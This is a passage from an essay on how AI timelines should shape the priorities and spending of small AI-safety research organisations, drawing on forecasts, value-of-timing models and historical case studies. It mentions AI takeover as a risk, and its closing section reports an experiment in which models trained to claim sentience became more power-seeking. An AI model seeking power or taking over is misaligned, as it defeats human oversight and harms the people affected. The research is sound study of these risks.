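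Slow work can also lose less of its value than people expect. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of writing a book in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so a new book would keep about 80% of its expected value. He had previously thought it was too late to write another one. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stay with it about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

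### What forecasters expect

Forecasts differ by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the surveyed experts gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. That date assumes AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, gave 2047. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development much. This means AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly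 of CLR, is a co-author of that forecast.

The last two columns of the table convert each median into a constant yearly rate, counting from 2026. These rates are rough, since the rate in real forecasts changes from year to year.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median | Spread | Rate h | Advantage of a one-year over a five-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms strong professionals in non-physical work | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | 0.03 | 1.1 times |
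| Ord, in Forethought | AI could take over if misaligned, and doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 | 80% interval of 3 to 100 years | 0.06 | 1.3 times |
| Kokotajlo earlier in 2026, cited in Forethought | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 | 0.17 | 2 times |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers alone beat the best human team without AI | 2027 | All the authors think 2027 likely | 0.7 | 16 times |

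The milestones differ, and a company could replace its researchers with AI some time before AI changes the rest of the world. Even so, the five-year project is nearly as promising as the one-year project in the first row, but almost hopeless in the last.

Individual forecasts also change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that progress was at 70–90% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. By November, new estimates from METR implied that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

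The long forecasts have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a model from Anthropic before the survey closed. Such errors about the near term are a reason to give the later dates less weight, though they do not prove that a forecaster is wrong about 2050.

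An organisation whose staff disagree about timelines should average the chances of being in time, not the rates (h). Suppose half the staff believe h is 0.7 and half believe it is 0.03. A five-year project has a 3% chance of being in time on the first view and 86% on the second, or about 45% overall. A one-year project has about a 73% chance overall, which makes it 1.6 times as likely to be in time. Averaging the rates first would have made it 4.3 times as likely. Slow projects fare better than the average rate suggests because most of their value lies in scenarios where AI comes late, and those scenarios remain possible even if AI might come next year.

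### Early and late work

Ord had considered the timing of research earlier, in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in the effective altruism movement. He started from the premise that people foresee the near future better than the distant future. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn later that the approach was wrong, that another risk mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. The same labour is therefore worth more closer to the danger, when people can see what is needed.

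Four other effects favour starting early. Changing course is worth more the sooner it happens. Skills and better organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them at the start. Growth compounds, and Ord thought an extra hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research has stages that must follow one another, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start, though Ord was least sure of this effect. He concluded that the coming decade should go mostly to setting direction, building skills and recruiting, with more research on specific risks in the decades after that. He thought specific research done immediately might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much early on.

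This was a fairly good argument for the kind of ethics and priorities research that small safety organisations were doing in 2014, since research on which risks matter most is a way of setting course. But it depended on the transition being decades away. Ord cited a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 95 times larger in 25 years, but only 1.7 times larger in three. If someone now expects the transition in 2028, they should expect recruitment to have hardly any time to compound, and nearsightedness is no longer much of a reason to wait.

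Even in his 2014 essay, Ord allowed some exceptions. Early research on a specific risk may show whether the risk is real, or make the subject respectable enough in academia to attract others. A reader of the essay added that doing some research helps a group attract people who are interested in research, rather than people who like discussing how to do it.

### Preparing for an early arrival

A scenario can merit more work than its probability alone would justify. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares two versions of the AI safety problem, one where people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years and one where this happens in 20 to 70 years. The value of an extra unit of work on either version is the probability of facing that version multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves it.

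Because he assumes logarithmic returns, the second factor is inversely proportional to all the work the problem will have received by the time people need a solution. If AI comes late, the problem will receive decades of work, much of it by people who have not yet entered the field. If AI comes soon, only those already available can help. Suppose the chance of an early arrival is 20%, and that the problem would receive 5,000 person-years of work if AI came early and 50,000 if it came late. An extra person-year aimed at the early case is worth 0.2/5,000, against 0.8/50,000 for the late case, so it is worth 2.5 times as much even though the early case is only a quarter as likely.

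Cotton-Barratt adds a third factor for nearsightedness, since researchers have a better idea of what will help in the near future. His full ratio of the value of early-case work to late-case work is therefore

(ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (work the late case will receive ÷ work the early case will receive)

He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate three factors. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3, so work on an early arrival came out roughly three times as valuable. These medians came from only five to eight people, and their answers varied widely. Estimates of the third factor ranged from 1.4 to 30.

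A second model assumes that work done today attracts more work later. If work on both problems grows exponentially, adding 1% to the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher until people need the solution. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much as the early one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late case was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that work on neither case was several orders of magnitude more valuable than work on the other, and leaned weakly towards more work on an early arrival.

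The argument needs updating because many people now work on the early case. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suggested that researchers avoided it because they didn't want to spend twenty years on something that would probably look silly afterwards. By 2026 Ord thought that people working on the AI transition were already hedging strongly against an early arrival and might be betting on it, though he still wanted governments and academics to do more. If most safety organisations plan for 2028, preparation for 2040 may be the more neglected work. An organisation therefore needs to know what the others are doing before it can use the ratio.

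Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also considers how good the future would be without an AI takeover, since preventing a takeover is worth more if that future is good. Two contributors separately estimated this for scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. One rated the 2035 future 29% better than the 2027 one, and the other rated it 54% better. Both rated the 2045 future well below the 2035 one, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. They admitted that they could easily have ranked the three scenarios differently on another day.

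For a small organisation, the more useful result is that the answer depends on the kind of work. Forethought concludes that direct work against AI takeover does most good if AI comes in the next few years, and that funders can do more if it comes somewhat later, since money takes time to spend well. Efforts to improve a future in which AI does not take over probably do most good if the transition is more than ten years away, because society is then more likely to survive to benefit from them. Much non-AI research is of this kind, including most ethics and much of the work on tyrants. A manager who believes AI will probably come by 2030 would have two reasons to avoid such research, because it often takes years and so would probably be finished too late, and because it would help least if AI came that soon, even if it were finished in time.

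### How fast to spend

Timelines also affect how quickly funders should spend their money. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), published by CLR, models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research or on influence over AI developers, and the rest earns a return. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The model searches for the spending schedule with the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible dates of AGI.

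In the middle scenario for the difficulty of AI safety, the best spending rate for the rest of the 2020s was about 30% of capital a year if the median date for AGI was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3%. If safety was hard, the best rate was about 35% for a median date of 2030 but only about 5% for 2050. The range is wider in this case because of the S-curve. When the problem is hard, a little preparation does almost nothing, so a funder with plenty of time should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

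The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook said he had sometimes spent no more than five minutes on one of his estimates. It also represents outsiders' research poorly, which the authors considered its biggest weakness. More than half the wealth they counted in effective altruism belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. The case for spending faster has since become easier to accept, partly because timelines have shortened.

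An organisation with six months of reserves has no endowment to spend over many years, but one of the model's inputs is directly relevant to what it studies. Cook guessed that if AGI did not arrive until 2050, between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful. At the lower figure, the research would lose about 12% of its value each year and keep only a quarter after twelve years. A theorem or a sound finding about how cruel people gain power should last much longer. So if AGI arrives late, slow work on other subjects is likely to be finished in time, and much of today's research on AI models will be out of date.

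### Whether AI makes other work pointless

Some people in effective altruism go further than any of these models supports, arguing that the approach of transformative AI makes work in other areas useless, or nearly so. This argument has three versions, which rely on different predictions.

Optimists argue that well-behaved, superhuman AI will solve the other problems better than people can, so there is little reason to spend years on malaria or factory farming if AI will end both. Critics reply that help before then still counts, and that the same reasoning would make AI safety research pointless, since AI could do that too. They also ask how AI would solve these problems. Many persist because of laws, money or conflicting interests, and new inventions may not remove those obstacles. AI could make meat substitutes cheap, but meat companies will use AI too, and it could make factory farming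 more profitable. An AI that faithfully does what most people want may not even try to end factory farming.

The reply is weaker for research than for campaigning, because research is closer to what AI does well. It still partly holds where new information has to come from people or the physical world, and where disagreement may not be due to a lack of intelligence. For example, moral philosophers have argued about some questions for centuries without settling them.

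The pessimistic version is that if people fail to control AI, everyone will die and nothing else will have mattered. This lowers the value of other work in proportion to the probability of extinction. If that probability is 10%, other work keeps 90% of its value. Only someone almost certain of extinction should think it loses nearly all its value. The same logic applies to nuclear war, yet people rarely conclude that the risk of it makes all other work pointless. A catastrophe that left people alive, such as a permanent dictatorship or a great expansion of factory farming, would make earlier work on tyranny or animal welfare more important. Organisations like CLR exist to prevent outcomes close to these.

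A third version of the argument is that AI will disrupt everything so thoroughly that present plans will be obsolete, so it is better to save resources and wait. But experts leave a subject when nobody pays them to work on it, and they may be hard to replace later. Some knowledge should also remain useful after the disruption, such as what motivates people or which animals can suffer. And if nobody can predict the effects of AI, the effects of today's AI safety work are uncertain too. Total disruption has also been predicted before without happening. In 1951 Bertrand Russell expected that by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable, human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed or a single government would rule the world.

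In all three versions, the value of the future depends on how the transition to AI goes, and only direct work on AI can affect that transition. The second claim is the weakest part of the argument when applied to a safety organisation, because the organisation's non-AI research is meant to help the transition go well. The arrival of AI does not by itself make that research irrelevant.

However, refuting these arguments does not show that anyone should do other work. As several readers pointed out in the debate, AI can *outweigh* another subject without *undercutting* it, which would mean lowering its value (b in the earlier formula). Whether AI outweighs the subject depends on how b compares with a. A study of the history of bridges may be as valuable as it was ten years ago and still be a poor use of a researcher who could do something better on AI.

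AI can change the decision even if it only partly undercuts other work. One reader suggested that it might remove 50–90% of the expected value of other causes without making them useless. In the example with 20 people already in the other subject, losing just over a third of the value would reduce the number of people the organisation should put there from ten to zero. AI can also make other work more valuable. Restricting access to the ingredients of biological weapons is only moderately useful while few people know how to make them, but becomes much more useful if AI supplies the knowledge. A general discount for all non-AI work would miss cases like this. Another reader warned against asking only whether one's present work still has some value. It would be a strange coincidence if the best projects for a world with AI in five years were the ones that looked best when AI seemed fifty years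 away.

### Problems that research may not solve in time

A more specific pessimism concerns the problems that would remain even if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted. These include the misuse of AI, conflict between AI systems, malevolent rulers, the welfare of AI systems and moral error. Researchers usually respond by writing an agenda and looking for people to work on it. Pessimists object that this will not work if transformative AI arrives within ten years. Some of the problems resemble philosophical questions on which people have made little progress in 300 years, and researchers often can't tell how far they have got.

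There are also several problems, and failing to solve even one of them might ruin the future. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 50% chance of being solved in time. The chance of solving all five is about 3%. A research programme that raised the chance of solving one problem from 50% to 60% would be a great success in its own field, but it would raise the overall chance only to 3.75%.

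People who accept this reasoning want to raise the chance of solving all the problems together. They might study which kinds of work would help with every problem at once, press for a pause in AI development, or try to stop at human-level AI and use it to work on the remaining problems. They might also look for ways to build a superintelligent AI that is good at philosophy and acts on its conclusions. This last idea is difficult because developers train AI by grading its output, and even experts have trouble grading original philosophy. Supporters of a pause have serious doubts about whether one is achievable.

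Critics think the list mixes hard problems with more ordinary ones. Getting AI systems to take account of animals and preventing tyrants from controlling AI look like political and engineering problems on which people can make visible progress. If human researchers can make progress on a problem, AI of equal ability should too. Some also argue that alignment is still the priority because a superintelligence with good values would solve the remaining problems itself. Whether that is right depends on what "alignment" means, since most technical work aims at AI that does what people want, and such an AI could efficiently carry out its owners' moral mistakes.

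The 3% calculation is also too pessimistic, because it assumes that the problems are independent and that each is either solved or not. A partial answer about the welfare of AI systems might prevent the worst treatment, and a better-informed government might handle all five problems better. A pause also competes with research less than it may seem to, because if it succeeded, h would fall and slow research begun now would be more likely to finish in time. Still, the argument gives a small organisation good reason to distrust any plan whose benefit depends on completely solving an old philosophical question by 2030.

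### Leaving research to AI

If AI will soon be able to do research, an organisation might leave its less urgent questions until then. Suppose a history project would take human researchers five years. If the organisation waited two years for good AI assistants that made the work ten times faster, the project would take two and a half years in total, and staff could do something else during the wait. At h = 0.2, waiting would raise the project's chance of being finished in time from 37% to 61%. If the assistants only doubled the speed, the project would take four and a half years in total and the chance would be 41%, about the same as starting now.

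This calculation overstates the benefit of waiting in one respect, because it treats the arrival of good assistants and the transition as separate events. AI that can do research is likely to speed up the development of AI, so the benefit of waiting depends on how long the gap between the two lasts. Forethought expects a longer gap if AI comes late, which would give safety organisations more time to use large numbers of AI systems as researchers while humans can still control them. Cook and Corlouer included a version of this gap in their model, as a "fire alarm" after which the funder knows that AGI is close. A six-month warning, during which the funder could spend 10% of its money, raised the expected chance of success by 36%, and a one-year warning with 20% of the money raised it by 56%. This is a reason to plan for the final months, though the alarm also increased the best rate of spending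 beforehand.

AI already does a good deal of research work. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimates Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. METR would not be surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports a higher estimate from Anthropic's employees for their own coding, which rose from a speed-up of 1.25 times to one of 4 times in seven months. The update suggests some exaggeration, and Kokotajlo's own median was 2. It also cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", the ability to choose promising research directions, on tasks whose answers the testers could verify.

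The last condition limits what these results imply for other subjects. Programs either run or fail, and software can check a formal proof, so an organisation that works on logic or decision theory may be able to hand over much of its mathematics to AI quite soon. An argument that s-risks matter more than extinction, or an interpretation of why Stalin's colleagues failed to stop him, is much harder to check. An AI assistant could produce hundreds of such arguments in a day, but someone would still have to decide which to believe. One of the update's authors thought that a lack of good judgement and alignment, rather than of technical skill, might come to limit even the automation of coding.

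The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) listed AI assistants for strategy research in its *2025 Plans* as one of three candidates for its main empirical agenda, alongside the personalities that language models develop and the behaviour of several models interacting. CLR thought it might one day make substantial progress on its own questions by directing AI assistants of human ability. It expected AI companies to put plenty of effort into automated engineers but to neglect assistants for conceptual and strategic work. If that is right, an organisation can't simply wait for a good AI philosopher or historian, because companies may have little reason to build one.

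Some research cannot wait, whatever the timelines. An organisation hiring next spring must decide its priorities before then, and a historian who wants to interview retired officials must do so while they are alive. Waiting makes more sense for large literature reviews, comparisons of many historical cases, and proofs, where the questions are clear and the material already exists. Even then, the organisation needs someone who knows the subject well enough to set the questions and recognise a bad answer. One experienced researcher may be enough for this, whereas the work itself would have taken a team of three.

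## Learning about AI by studying other subjects

When a safety organisation employs a historian of technology, it often hopes to learn something about AI. The case for doing so depends on four claims. The first is that nobody can observe the AI systems that matter most, because nobody has built them yet. The second is that some other technology, institution or mind resembles those systems in a relevant respect. The third is that the resemblance is close enough for facts about one to change what people should believe about the other. The fourth is that somebody would act differently as a result. All four have to be true, so a manager who accepts the first, and gives each of the others a 50% chance if the ones before it hold, should expect only one such project in eight to be useful.

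### Sudden jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' investigation of sudden progress began with a disagreement about whether AI would approach human ability gradually or in a large jump. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, first published in 2018, a large jump would make it more likely that one group gets far enough ahead to dominate everyone else, or that a great deal depends on a single moment of deployment. A safety organisation that expects gradual progress therefore has less reason to plan for either.

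AI Impacts' researchers looked for past jumps in progress and measured them. According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they gathered about ninety suggestions from friends, readers, Facebook, Quora and image searches for graphs showing abrupt changes. They also offered rewards for strong examples, ranging from $50 to $500 according to Discover. They then chose measures for which they could find data, and left out those that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. About fifty of the suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

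They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. Jumps of more than ten years counted as substantial, and jumps of more than a hundred as large. A researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear break from a well-established trend.

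The finished collection covered 37 trends, or 38 by a slightly different count. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first working transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second working transatlantic telegraph cable
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
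- the nuclear bomb
- the intercontinental missile
- a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures

Five more events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Nuclear weapons are the most familiar case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power.

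AI Impacts also gives much higher figures for the same project: 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. These totals include jumps in trends so patchy or irregular that a surprising data point means little. For example, two eighteenth-century cotton gins appear more than a thousand years ahead of trend, perhaps only because so few records of earlier machines survive. The totals also count an event once for every measure it affected, so the transatlantic flight of 1919 counts twice, for passenger speed and for military payload speed.

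| | All substantial jumps | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that produced them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

### How far the count applies to AI

The researchers looked for jumps, so their sample contains more of them than a random set of technologies would. AI Impacts acknowledges this and calls the result a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. On average, each trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. Taken at face value, that gives any one measure of AI about a 1% chance of such a jump in a decade. But someone who followed fifty independent measures would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one, so the base rate is of little use until people agree on which measures matter.

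The counts also depend on how the researchers extended each trend. They normally assumed straight-line or exponential growth, which puts the *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of Royal Navy ships had been growing faster than exponentially. If the researchers had extended that curve, the *Great Eastern* would have been only 11 or 13 years early.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo criticised loose appeals to the "outside view". The term originally meant reference class forecasting, which estimates the probability of an event from how often similar events happened in similar situations. Kokotajlo had noticed people using it for many other things, including deference to experts, bare intuitions about what is likely, and suspicion of anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses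 involved a reference class, so people were trusting other methods because of a reputation that reference classes had earned. He did not object to most of these methods, but he wanted people to name the one they were using. He described an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, since it can have fewer cases and weaker similarities.

AI Impacts' count falls between the two. It covers dozens of trends, but the researchers chose them partly because they expected jumps. Ships and superconductors also have little in common with AI except that people worked to improve them. Neither of the two AI trends contains a ten-year jump. The best chess program was at most about five years ahead of trend. AlexNet, the program that made neural networks popular for image recognition in 2012, was less than ten years ahead, though the researchers had only two earlier years of contest results to compare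 it with.

Some critics reject this approach entirely. One argued that anybody free to choose the technology, the measure and the period can find any pattern in history. In this critic's view, people could have foreseen the power of nuclear weapons by comparing the mass of uranium with the mass of its fission products, which shows how much energy fission releases, but not by looking at a graph of conventional explosives. This is a good objection to using past trends to predict the size of a particular jump. But nobody discovered fission until late 1938, and someone deciding before then how much to prepare for surprises would still have wanted to know how often they happen.

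The case studies may be more useful for showing how jumps happen. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew about as fast as a fast ocean liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. The transatlantic speed record therefore jumped once aeroplanes had enough range, although their speed had improved gradually over sixteen years.

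AI might replace workers suddenly even if it improved steadily, because a system that had mastered most parts of a job could not replace a worker until it mastered the last one. AI Impacts considered this argument in 2018 and was not persuaded, partly because new technology can usually assist people before it replaces them. Researchers can use history to decide what to look for, and can now check the argument by studying how companies use AI.

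### What the count changed

The investigation changed at least one person's mind. In 2018, when it had verified about five cases, AI Impacts called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low". By 2020 its co-founder, Katja Grace, thought jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common. Another reader misremembered the investigation as concluding that jumps hardly ever happen, and was surprised to see so many when returning to it two years later.

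A plan that changed is harder to find. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes how safety researchers became less confident that AI would take off through a sudden jump. It lists AI Impacts' earlier work and an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as further reading. But the historical evidence had made jumps seem *more* common to Grace, so arguments about AI itself probably did more to lower confidence than the historical cases of ships and bridges did. In AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace had complained that years of debate about this had changed few minds.

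By late 2026 people could measure the speed of AI progress more directly. METR, for example, estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In AI Impacts' terms, a year at double speed puts AI only one year ahead of trend, far too little to count as a jump. In 2018 AI Impacts had discussed the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. It said each step would be only slightly faster than the one before, so progress would not strictly be discontinuous, but it could feel much the same to people living through it. AI Impacts doubted that this would happen, since feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else, but it said that quantitative models of the loop could make the argument strong. METR obtained the sort of evidence such a model needs by studying an AI company.

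The ten-year threshold also fits slow technologies better than fast ones. If a measure of AI ability doubles every six months, a ten-year jump multiplies it by about a million and a one-year jump multiplies it by four. AI Impacts' method would not count the one-year jump, which could still leave a safety team badly unprepared.

Two readers of the results disagreed about whether to continue the work. One thought it had already taught people most of what it could about AI timelines and wanted the researchers to move to other questions. The other, a specialist in the subject, pointed out that almost nobody else was studying it. Both may be right, but neglect is a reason to add researchers only if the next result would be useful. A small organisation that wants to know in 2026 how suddenly AI will progress would probably learn more from a month of measurements like METR's than from several more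 histories of ships or bridges.

### People who tried to limit a technology

History may also help with a question about safety work itself, which is whether efforts like it ever succeed. Grace studied two well-known candidates for MIRI. In Grace (2015), *The Asilomar Conference*, she used a list of six features that might make AI safety work unlikely to succeed, drawn up after a conversation with Alexander Berger of GiveWell:

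- The problem is new.
- Few eminent scientists are worried about it.
- The prediction of danger is complicated.
- The remedy is useful for little else.
- People get few chances to learn from mistakes.
- Work begins fifteen years or more before the expected danger.

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) explains why to study past cases of people acting early on a risk. If history contains few successes, people may have tried and failed, or they may rarely have tried. Only a record of failures would justify pessimism about AI safety.

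The Asilomar conference of February 1975 concerned recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford had joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer to DNA from a common gut bacterium. The group planned to put the combined DNA back into the bacterium, but Berg stopped after a colleague warned of the danger. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments, and scientists everywhere observed it. Participants at the conference ended the moratorium and wrote safety guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health made these a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

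The feared dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, and scientists still disagree about whether the participants should have known that. Grace found that the conference improved laboratory safety in general, and that the participants wanted, among other things, to avoid government regulation. She could not establish whether the guidelines would have been enough if the danger had been real. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. That halves the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if it would destroy civilisation, the procedures only delay this by about a month.

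Grace concluded that Asilomar resembled AI safety work in several ways but differed in two important ones. Eminent biologists led Asilomar, whereas AI researchers seldom led work on AI risk in 2015. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do, while AI safety researchers were preparing for something they mostly expected to be more than fifteen years away. Both differences have since shrunk. Several of the most eminent AI researchers now publicly warn about the risks, and some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research within about a year. Asilomar is therefore a poor test of the long-range work MIRI was doing in 2015, but it may be a better guide to what AI developers could agree on today.

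Grace's other subject was Leó Szilárd, the physicist who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, when few scientists took the idea seriously. The British War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, how Szilárd thought a patent would help, since patents usually make ideas public. Szilárd's purpose remains unclear. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's findings, lists two possible aims, keeping the technology secret and alerting the military, and concludes that the patent achieved neither.

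Szilárd had more success in 1939 and 1940, when he persuaded many physicists and journal editors to withhold sensitive results. This secrecy largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie published a paper in France on the neutrons that fission releases, which led several powers to start weapons programmes. Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but it was far behind the American one for other reasons. His letter with Einstein to President Roosevelt led to a government committee, but the committee does not seem to be why the American programme later accelerated. MIRI noted that nobody had independently checked Grace's conclusions.

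Other researchers describe the same episode differently. Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021), counts the secrecy campaign and Asilomar as the two most successful cases of scientists or companies governing themselves. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that Szilárd and his colleagues failed to influence decisions about the bomb. Langosco's review of their report, *Linkpost* (2022), accepts the weaker lesson that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with. They disagree partly about what counts as success. Szilárd persuaded many physicists to keep quiet, but this may have made little difference to the war. Anyone using his story as evidence for a plan should first decide which of these outcomes the plan is meant to achieve.

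Loke's study was a summer project at CLR, and it shows how cheap such work can be. Loke gathered 20 leads, spent one to two hours on each, scored them for similarity to AI development and kept six for analysis. Self-governance seemed more likely when the following conditions held:

- People could see the risk.
- Governments looked ready to step in.
- The field was small.
- Journals or large customers gave their support.
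- Eminent scientists gave their support.

Four companies, for example, controlled 80% of the market for synthetic DNA when the industry agreed to screen its orders. Loke acknowledged that the findings "aren't particularly insightful" and that many of the cases came from biotechnology. Also, somebody made an effort in all six cases. To learn what makes an effort likely, a researcher would need to compare them with cases where the same conditions held and nobody acted.

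Loke's main practical conclusion was that safety advocates should connect long-term dangers to problems people already notice, and prepare to take advantage of warning signs. A reader objected that the cases show that visible risks matter, but not how best to make a risk visible. Historical studies often identify a condition for success without showing whether another researcher could bring it about.

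AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has since begun collecting cases in which someone gave up a profitable technology because of harm to others. This work is more relevant to a current decision, because an organisation considering a campaign to pause AI needs to know whether anyone has ever resisted such strong incentives. A few clear cases would be enough to show that this has happened, but not to estimate how likely it is with AI. More cases would improve that estimate only if the incentives were comparable.

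Researchers who use historical comparisons often make modest claims about their value. A RAND report found no perfect analogue for AI among past systems of technology governance, but found lessons in each. In a study of the atomic bomb, Ord (2022) compares its history to "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", which may alert people to dangers or strategies they had not considered. If that is what history offers, a few weeks of reading may provide most of the benefit, and an organisation needs a stronger reason to employ a historian permanently.

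### Brains and evolution

People have often used the human brain as evidence about AI, because it was a working example of general intelligence long before language models existed. One argument for sudden progress in AI is that humans are vastly more successful than other apes in some ways, even though their lineages split recently by evolutionary standards. A small improvement in intelligence might therefore produce a huge gain in ability, in AI as well as in animals.

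AI Impacts gave two replies in 2018. The first was that evolution did not select for the ability to do physics or build cities, so the late appearance of these skills may be weak evidence of how quickly they improve when someone is trying to improve them. The second was that human success may owe more to language, which lets groups accumulate discoveries, than to the cleverness of individuals. AI Impacts also suggested research that could strengthen or weaken the argument, such as comparing individual humans and apes on particular mental abilities. Psychologists and biologists could thus provide evidence on a question about AI. But developers can now observe how a model's abilities change as they make it larger, which answers much of the same question for the kind of AI they are building.

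Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks the most dangerous AI will be of a different kind from language models. In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025), he says that human intelligence comes mainly from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He believes this algorithm is more powerful than language models and that nobody yet knows how it works. He expects that someone will eventually work it out or invent something similar, and that superintelligence will follow.

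On this view, neuroscience provides direct evidence about the future system's design. Byrnes studies human social instincts because people learn partly from internal rewards, yet most are not completely ruthless in pursuing their goals. If researchers understood how the brain produces concern for other people, they might be able to write reward functions (the formulas that define success for a learning system) that have a similar effect in AI. This reason for studying another subject is unusually specific, because it identifies what the brain and the AI would share, and a result would suggest something for an engineer to build.

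The argument depends on how AI gets built. If language models or their close descendants become superintelligent first, knowledge of the cortex may come too late or apply to the wrong system. Progress in language models since Byrnes published his plans makes that more likely. But language models could also help someone discover the brain's algorithm sooner, so his scenario remains possible. If few others are preparing for it, assigning some researchers to it is worthwhile even if it is not the most probable scenario.

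The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has explored many such comparisons at once by bringing people from the natural and social sciences into AI safety, with mentors who already work in the field. An evolutionary biologist might study how competition shapes the behaviour of learning systems, while an economist might study how groups of these systems make decisions. Part of the mentor's job is to notice when a comparison fails, because a specialist in another subject may not know enough about AI to do so. A small organisation can get some of the same benefit by having one researcher spend some time working with an outside specialist, and hiring the specialist only if the comparison yields a testable prediction.

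### Experiments on present models

In 2015, when AI Impacts published the first version of its investigation, safety researchers had no general-purpose AI systems to test. They now have many, and can use experiments to study some questions that once required an analogy. For example, a researcher might expect traits that go together in people to go together in language models. Hunter and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk studied how strengthening one trait in a model changes others, and found that the pattern partly resembled the correlations in humans. But models that they trained to claim sentience often became more power-seeking, a connection that few people would have predicted from human psychology.

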